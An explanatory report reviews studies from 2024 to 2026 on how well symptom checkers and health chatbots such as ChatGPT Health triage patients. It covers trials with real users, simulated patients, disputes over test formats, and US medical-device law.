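Semigran and colleagues' results look better when compared with the alternatives people had. The Harvard team judged the tools roughly equal to the telephone triage lines that family practices use. The tools also did better than web searches. They recommended emergency care in 80% of urgent cases, while other studies had found that searches for urgent symptoms led to such advice only 64% of the time. The cases differed between studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the Rhode Island study, Fraser likewise found the 14% rate of risky advice similar to rates in studies of telephone and nurse triage.

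Software can also reach people whom a telephone line serves badly. Wyatt (2015) mentions people who are too shy to call or have difficulty speaking in *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, an editorial published with the BMJ audit. Wyatt also cites a 1976 study in which people were more honest with a computer than with a doctor about how much they drank.

These benefits depend on what people do with the advice, and there is little evidence on that. In the Dutch study, 65% of users said they intended to follow the app's recommendation. But in another study, most patients in a family doctor's waiting room still wanted to see the doctor after a symptom checker told them to wait and care for themselves. People don't always follow telephone advice either. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues cite an evaluation of the NHS 111 line in which 11% of the callers whom staff advised to care for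 themselves or see a family doctor went to an emergency department anyway.

A Canadian study of 581 patients gives the most favourable estimate of what a symptom checker could achieve. The tool chose the right level of care for 73% of them, and the patients chose correctly 58% of the time. If everyone had followed the tool's advice, hospital visits would have fallen by 55%, but delayed care could have harmed 2% to 3% of the patients. The researchers did not measure how many people would have followed the advice.

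## Trials of chatbots with members of the public, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 language models could pass written medical licensing exams, and some people in medicine and government saw chatbots as a "new front door" to health care, the first place patients would go for advice. This view assumed that a model that could produce the right answer would also communicate it effectively to a patient.

Chatbots are harder to test than symptom checkers, which use set questions and a fixed list of conditions. The quality of a chatbot's advice depends heavily on what users write and how they word it, so a test without users could miss serious problems.

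### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults online and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants played the patient, naming the conditions they thought relevant and choosing one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

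The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors wrote them and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for naming any condition on the four doctors' combined list. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

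The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models without participants.

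| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. Whichever of the three models they used, participants named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing,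 and they tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), described chatbots as "less helpful than search engines". This fits the results for naming conditions, but the groups were about equal at choosing care. In the same release Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, said AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The study did not test this, because no group of participants consulted a doctor.

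### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone and 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The larger drop came after the model had named a relevant condition, which participants left out of their final answers in roughly half of those conversations.

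To see why, the team read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. The participant's first message left out important facts in 16 of them, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which a doctor would normally have asked about.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants wrote down an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

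In the most alarming example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of a haemorrhage. GPT-4o correctly advised that person to seek emergency care, and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. The model had some reason to respond differently, but the symptoms of the person told to lie down could also have meant meningitis, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

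Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. A single matching condition earned credit, so longer lists had an advantage, and a model asked to name every relevant condition may well list more than the 1.3 that participants listed on average. The scoring matters less for the level of care, where everyone gave a single answer. The gap was also smaller there, partly because the models were right only 56% of the time.

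Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

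### Objections to the study

All three models dated from 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. Newer models might avoid some of the mistakes in the transcripts, such as giving a participant in Britain the Australian emergency number. But the old models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could not have closed much of that gap. A newer chatbot would have to be better at asking questions and making its main advice clear.

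The participants were also acting out written scenarios, so they could only reread the scenario for details that someone in real pain could supply, such as exactly where it hurts. They earned £2.25, and had less reason to persist than a frightened patient. On the other hand, they started with a clear written account of their symptoms, which real patients have to put together themselves. It is hard to know whether real patients would have done better or worse.

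The control group could use any source, so the study compared chatbots with what people already do rather than with no help. A control group today would see more AI-written search summaries than one in 2024, when few searches returned them.

A larger trial, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could answer some of these objections. It compared AI with ordinary internet searches, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results.

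### Chatbots that interview the user

When users leave out important facts, the chatbot can ask for them. In Google's study *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two chatbots. The standard one asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, while the other, built to seek context, almost always asked something. People found the second chatbot more helpful and more relevant to their situation, but no easier to use.

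Google's *SymptomAI* study tested whether a chatbot is more accurate when it asks users about their symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, it randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app, all describing their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the questions medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

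An answer counted as correct if the software's top five diagnoses included the one from the participant's health-care provider. All four versions that interviewed users were more accurate than the one that let users lead, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. The versions that asked medical-school questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

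Other clinicians read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of likely diagnoses. The software's lists had 2.56 times the odds of including the reported diagnosis. But the clinicians could not question the patients, so the comparison covers only the interpretation of a finished transcript. The accuracy results come only from the 1,228 participants, about 9% of the total, who reported a diagnosis.

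*SymptomAI* scored the list that the software produced, whereas the Oxford team scored what people wrote down afterwards, so the difference between Oxford's 34.5% and *SymptomAI*'s figure of about 75% does not measure how much interviewing raises accuracy. The closest Oxford equivalent to the 75% is the 69% of conversations in which the model named a relevant condition. Google's study is good evidence that questions help a chatbot reach the right diagnosis, but it did not test whether people recognised it on the list or chose the right level of care. Most of the loss of accuracy in the Oxford study came at that stage.

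Another possible remedy is to teach users how to talk to a chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o mini, but half first had short lessons, with videos of up to 30 seconds on topics such as how to start a conversation. Evaluators who read the conversations rated the taught group's awareness of its own health needs at 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the others. People aged 40 and over gained about twice as much as younger people. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial measured only the effect of the lessons. The researchers had wanted a group that received usual care, but too few doctors were available, and those who were available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

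### Chatbots used before an appointment

Several trials gave patients a chatbot shortly before they saw a doctor, who could correct any bad advice.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. The chatbot asked users about their upcoming visit, explained what to expect, and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. The control group used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 adults.

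| | Visit-preparation chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patients satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

The difference in safety was not statistically significant. Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, which may be the study's most useful finding for anyone judging chatbots. A company that tracks only user satisfaction could therefore miss poor medical advice.

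The study randomly assigned 5,960 people, but most never started a conversation. Clinicians rated only conversations in which the user had finished the preparation, so the ratings would exclude people who gave up because the chatbot was unhelpful. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a clinician. Among them, 72% of the visit-preparation group and 69% of the control group had raised the topics they had prepared, so there is little sign yet that the chatbot changed the appointments.

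*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, included a group without a chatbot. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone before their appointment and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used one. Specialists rated the coordination of care much higher when patients had used the chatbot, and those patients found it easier to communicate. Shorter visits let a busy clinic see more people, but they benefit patients only if the doctor does not miss anything as a result.

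Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE, an AI system for medical interviews, with 100 patients who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from patients' records eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. But the patients' doctors had received the list before the appointment, so it may have influenced some of those diagnoses. Clinicians who rated treatment plans without knowing who had written them found AMIE's about as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective.

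These patients faced less risk than most chatbot users. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and the supervising doctor corrected AMIE's errors with the patient after each chat. No chat was stopped for safety reasons, which is encouraging, but a danger that arises once in 100 conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a study of 100 patients.

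### What the studies measured

None of these studies measured whether patients' health improved.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | Usual sources, such as search | Correct conditions and level of care in acted scenarios |
| *SymptomAI* | 13,917 | Chatbot that let users lead | Match with diagnoses participants reported |
| Li and colleagues | 2,113 | Same chatbot without lessons | Ratings of health awareness |
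| Tan and colleagues | 802 | Plain chatbot | Ratings by patients and clinicians |
| *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* | 2,069 | No chatbot | Length of visit; ratings by patients and specialists |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 | No control group | Match with final diagnosis; ratings |

A wider review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, also found that research on chatbots for assessing symptoms relied mostly on what people thought of the tools or intended to do, and rarely observed whether they went to a doctor.

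Measuring health outcomes requires very large trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of AI that advised clinicians rather than patients, counted deaths and hospital admissions at 16 sites. There were 17 among patients whose clinicians worked without the AI (0.4%) and 14 among those whose clinicians had it (0.3%). With so few events, the result is compatible with anything from a 70% cut in the odds of serious harm to a near doubling. Even a simple trial would need about 55,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.4% to 0.3%. A trial that size would be expensive for a hospital but easier for a company with a popular app. Google enrolled 40,000 unpaid participants in *SymptomAI* through a notification to Fitbit users.

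The trials also lag behind the products. Google's studies used models from its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 families, and no published trial appears to have tested the chatbots the public was using in late 2026.

### Simulated patients

Some developers use a language model to play the patient because human trials are slow. This method has the same advantages as written cases and also tests how a chatbot handles a conversation.

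In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used this method on three WhatsApp health chatbots: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes coaching in Kenya and one for lung screening in India. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played users whose language, budget and habits came from real conversations, and a second copy of the model graded the chatbots' answers. The team ran each chatbot on two underlying models and generated more than 5,000 turns of conversation.

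The chatbots often recognised an emergency but became less cautious when the user played it down. In one case, a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly treated this as urgent. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, it told her that this could be normal, although she had given it no good reason to change its advice. Real patients might play down symptoms in the same way because they are frightened, short of money or unable to miss work, and they would probably find the reassuring answer helpful.

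At first, the Kenyan chatbot maintained its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised its instructions and the software around the model, it did so in all nine. Some faults were unrelated to the model's medical judgement. In one conversation, the software ended the session after a polite reply from the user, although the chatbot had just warned of dangerously high blood pressure after childbirth. The South African chatbot improved less. In a suspected case of meningitis, the revised version refused to say that the child could wait until morning, but still recommended only a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

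These tests found faults that the developers could fix, but they cannot show how often real users would encounter those faults. Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real users by repeating their study with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

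The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher for choosing the level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

Later research suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on non-medical tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative, too alike and too rarely frustrated, which made the AI systems they tested look more successful. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that language models playing patients with breathing problems reproduced the medical content fairly well but differed from humans in style and emotion. Those humans were also playing patients, so the difference from people who are ill could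 be larger. Mittal and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling their simulated users to argue and resist, but did not check the results against those of real users.

Before recruiting the public for the Chinese trial of lessons, Li and colleagues tried the lessons on virtual patients, whose health awareness rose by 1.25 points. In the trial with real people, it rose by 0.61 points. The simulation correctly predicted that the lessons would help, but it overestimated the gain by a factor of about two.

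## ChatGPT Health and the dispute over testing chatbots on written cases

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and two days later researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York began testing it on written cases. Such a test takes only days, so it can cover a product that people are using now. The researchers reported that ChatGPT Health missed half the emergencies. A second team then argued that much of this result came from how the first team had asked the questions.

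### The product

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect Apple Health data, apps such as MyFitnessPal and Peloton, and, in the United States, their medical records. OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance plans. It said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. But OpenAI also wrote that doctors had helped shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and judging that urgency is a form of triage.

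OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health only to a small group of users and put others on a waiting list. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports about 40 million daily users, but this appears to be OpenAI's count of people who ask health questions anywhere in ChatGPT. In July OpenAI began offering the health features to all US adults. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health space, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user allows it. Microsoft offers a rival assistant called Copilot Health.

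### OpenAI's own testing

OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians had commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. They also helped build HealthBench, a test that uses realistic health conversations instead of exam questions. For each conversation, physicians list what a good reply should include and avoid, and assign points to each item, with negative points for harmful content. A language model then checks the reply against the list. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

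A decent score can hide a dangerous omission, much as a high agreement rate could with Watson. Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the list gives 10 points for advising an ambulance and 5 each for asking about other symptoms, explaining possible causes and using plain language. A reply that does everything except advise an ambulance earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. OpenAI's launch announcement gave neither a HealthBench score for the product nor a rate of missed emergencies.

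### The Mount Sinai test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes, based on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as blood tests and blood pressure. The vignettes were written in the patient's voice, but with more precision than most patients could manage. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide which of four levels of care was correct for each vignette. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the rest.

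The team ran each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race (Black or white), sex, difficulty getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered misleading reassurance or alarm. That produced 960 responses. These are the results for the 30 vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
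| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department, and most of its errors in that group were recommendations for an unnecessary appointment. It over-triaged 95% of the non-urgent cases that gave only symptoms, compared with 34% of those that included findings such as test results. For example, it usually told a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat to see a doctor within 48 hours, but never did so when the vignette included a negative strep test. Few people with a sore throat have had that test before they ask a chatbot, so the 95% figure is probably closer to what users would experience.

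### The four vignettes behind the 52%

The 52% represents 33 of 64 responses, which all came from four vignettes about two illnesses. One was a serious asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies, which it did not count in the 52%. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper gives the number of under-triaged responses for each illness:

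| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 16 responses to each vignette are answers to nearly the same question. If all 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% would run from about 39% to 64%. If the variations in race, sex and so on had made no difference, the test would in effect have had four responses, two of them wrong, and the interval would run from about 7% to 93%. The true uncertainty lies between these two extremes, but neither interval accounts for the choice of illnesses, which matters most. Under-triage was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. Pooling all six emergencies gives 17%, but that is no better an estimate of real-world risk, because the team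 deliberately chose textbook examples for the added cases.

A reviewer of the Mount Sinai paper raised the same problem, writing in the peer review file that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

The asthma failures are still worrying. The 36-year-old patient has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which can mean that someone who has been breathing hard is becoming exhausted. ChatGPT Health called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies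 right, but in more complicated cases it often misjudged how long a patient could wait.

The 52% also depends on the answer key. For 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the doctors accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in 73% of responses to these scenarios. A stricter key would have counted many of those responses as errors, while a key that accepted the less urgent option for asthma would have cut the missed emergencies from 33 to 5.

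### Reassurance from relatives and crisis messages

In the vignettes with two acceptable levels of care, ChatGPT Health changed its usual advice in 13% of responses when a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and in 3% when nobody had. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The practical effect was smaller than might be expected from the odds ratio, because only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13%) than without one (18%), but this difference could be due to chance.

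The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger. The team then added five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts to its original two. Across all seven, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses.

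Mount Sinai described the banners as "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they sometimes appeared for patients with no method in mind and failed to appear for patients who had one. The evidence for an inversion is weak. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about patients with a method and 23 of 96 about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from one of the three scenarios. The data do show that the banner was unreliable, which is a serious problem in itself. Some responses without a banner still addressed the danger. ChatGPT Health told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 48 hours in all 32 responses.

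### The argument over the format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. In the test, it had to give a recommendation from a single message. The Mount Sinai team replied, according to Digital Health Insights, that the vignettes had given ChatGPT Health clear and standardised information. In their paper, the team argues that it would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that real users give, and cites the Oxford study, in which people left out important facts. The team was more cautious in the peer review file, telling a reviewer that only a direct test could establish how far real messages would change the results.

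Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). Most of the team work at Macquarie University in Sydney, including Enrico Coiera, who had criticised the Watson and Babylon studies. The team objected to the instructions in the Mount Sinai prompt, which told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

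In the first version of its paper, published in March, the team tested five models on 17 scenarios of its own. Accuracy was 64% under restrictions like those in the Mount Sinai test and 70% when the models received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely. The most striking result came from an asthma case run 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The team concluded that the failures came from the format rather than the models' ability.

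That conclusion was too strong. Language models had written the 17 scenarios under a doctor's direction, and the ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than Mount Sinai's. The comparison also changed several things at once. In a later version of the paper, the team therefore tested six models on the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, comments and so on. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might write it, keeping all the facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

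| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did slightly worse when they answered a patient's message in free text. The team withdrew the general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage and changed the paper's title from "not model capability" to "not only model capability".

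Measured under-triage of the four emergency vignettes tripled between the first format and the third, although the facts of each case stayed the same. Much of the increase came from converting the models' free-text answers into letter ratings. In free text, the models typically told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test was high or they could not do one. The Mount Sinai scale has no option between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The language models that scored the answers often rated same-day advice as the 24-to-48-hour option, which counted as a miss. They rated none of the missed emergencies as less urgent than that.

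One doctor, a co-author of the paper, audited a sample of the answers and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor also disagreed with Mount Sinai that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. This is one doctor's opinion against that of three. Conditional advice is also harder for a patient to follow than a plain instruction, and people in the Oxford study often failed to take in what a chatbot had told them.

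### What survives on each side

The Macquarie results make it hard to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT misses emergencies. The 52% figure came from two illnesses, and the measured rate for the same four vignettes can vary from 17% to 50% when only the format changes. The Macquarie team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, so they did not show that it would have done better in another format.

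Some of ChatGPT Health's failures probably had little to do with format. The six newer models recommended emergency care in all 12 runs of the original prompt for the asthma patient with test results. ChatGPT Health had advised waiting when given the same prompt, and in 13 of its 16 responses to that vignette overall. At the time it ran on gpt-5-mini, a smaller model than OpenAI's best, which may explain the difference. The asthma vignette without test results was hard for all the models. The six newer ones recommended emergency care in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none with a patient's wording and a free-text answer.

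The Macquarie data also strengthen Mount Sinai's concern about reassurance. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis symptoms in all eight runs without a comment from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight runs that included such a comment. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 runs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the Macquarie paper. Mount Sinai said the team planned to keep testing updated versions of ChatGPT Health and other consumer tools.

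### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger set of emergencies gave a much lower miss rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. Language models drafted the cases and turned them into messages from the patient or, about a quarter of the time, from someone else, such as a relative. The messages were long, typically about 560 words, and contained every fact needed for triage. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft.

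The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%, which is wide for 415 responses because the researchers accounted for repeated use of the same 28 vignettes and 15 chatbots. In the missed cases, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but pointed to the absence of suicidal intent or violence. They gave high confidence ratings for all 23 wrong answers, so users could not have spotted the errors from the stated confidence.

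Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots were right in only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these cases were ambiguous, and clinicians who rated the same vignettes agreed with one another less often on the middle levels of urgency than on the highest and lowest.

The format made little difference this time. When the researchers removed the four options and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots missed 3.8% of emergencies. Psychiatric cases may be less sensitive to format than asthma, or the one-sentence limit may have prevented the long conditional answers that were hard to score in the Macquarie study.

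Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, on the Mount Sinai cases. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, and all of these errors occurred in versions without test results. That rate is still based on the same two illnesses.

### Whether the advice is clear

CARE-BENCH, in which Hua and colleagues released each patient's story a piece at a time, tests whether models ask the follow-up questions that the Mount Sinai prompt had banned. Its cases are in a patient's words. Without special instructions, 11 models limited themselves to asking for more information in just 19% of the replies where that was the right step. They were more accurate when they had the whole story. On one set of cases, with a brief safety instruction, they chose the right action 58% of the time across all stages and 74% at the final stage.

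The models also made different trade-offs. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 10% of the cases that needed it and recommended it in 17% of those that did not. Gemini Pro missed more of the urgent cases (37%) but sent fewer of the less serious ones to urgent care (6%).

Hua and colleagues would judge many of the free-text answers in the Macquarie study more harshly than the Macquarie team did. In their dizziness example, ChatGPT first advised lying down, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, some common causes, and finally its questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a conditional plan a reasonable first turn in a conversation, while Hua and colleagues think a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a reply. Both could be right, since advice can be medically sound and still too hard to follow.

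### Potentially severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm that could result from following AI advice. Its cases were written for doctors. The team adapted them from questions that family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering them to protect patients' privacy. For 100 cases in ten specialties, 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as potentially severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

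In a version of the paper with tests from spring 2026, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. The rate may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the AI had only implied it.

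These percentages do not apply directly to the public. A patient cannot order a scan or prescribe a drug, and rarely has the details a doctor would include in a letter to a specialist. The finding about omissions is more relevant, because people without medical training would find it especially hard to notice what an answer had left out. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help, but even they often left out the AI's good suggestions, and they scored lower than the leading models did alone.

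### Which models the tests covered

| Test | Cases written for | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Patients, with clinical detail | ChatGPT Health on gpt-5-mini |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Patients, in original and rewritten forms | Six in the main test, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Patients and relatives | 15, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
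| Hua and colleagues | Patients | 11, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Doctors | 20 recent language models, including GPT-5.4, and four clinical tools |

By July, ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 Instant for free users' health questions and offered GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, and that every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder version of its test. OpenAI did not give a rate of missed emergencies in either its January or July announcement.

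Outside evidence on GPT-5.5 is encouraging but limited. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Breathing problems were ChatGPT Health's worst area in January, though the cases were different.

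Newer models do not always triage better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model recognised more emergencies in two families, fewer in one and the same share in the fourth. Most of the chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in how serious a case had to be before they recommended emergency care. A developer can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making a model more cautious, though this usually increases over-triage.

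## Whether a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device

OpenAI could launch ChatGPT Health without showing a regulator how often it missed emergencies, because the FDA does not regulate it as a medical device. Whether the agency should regulate it that way depends mainly on the intent the law attributes to OpenAI.

### Intended use in US law

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose. The statute covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention, and the FDA applies this to software as well as hardware. Products with similar technology can therefore be classified differently. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), magnifying spectacles for people with impaired vision are a medical device, but an app that turns a phone into a magnifying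 glass is not if its maker does not intend it for a specific medical purpose.

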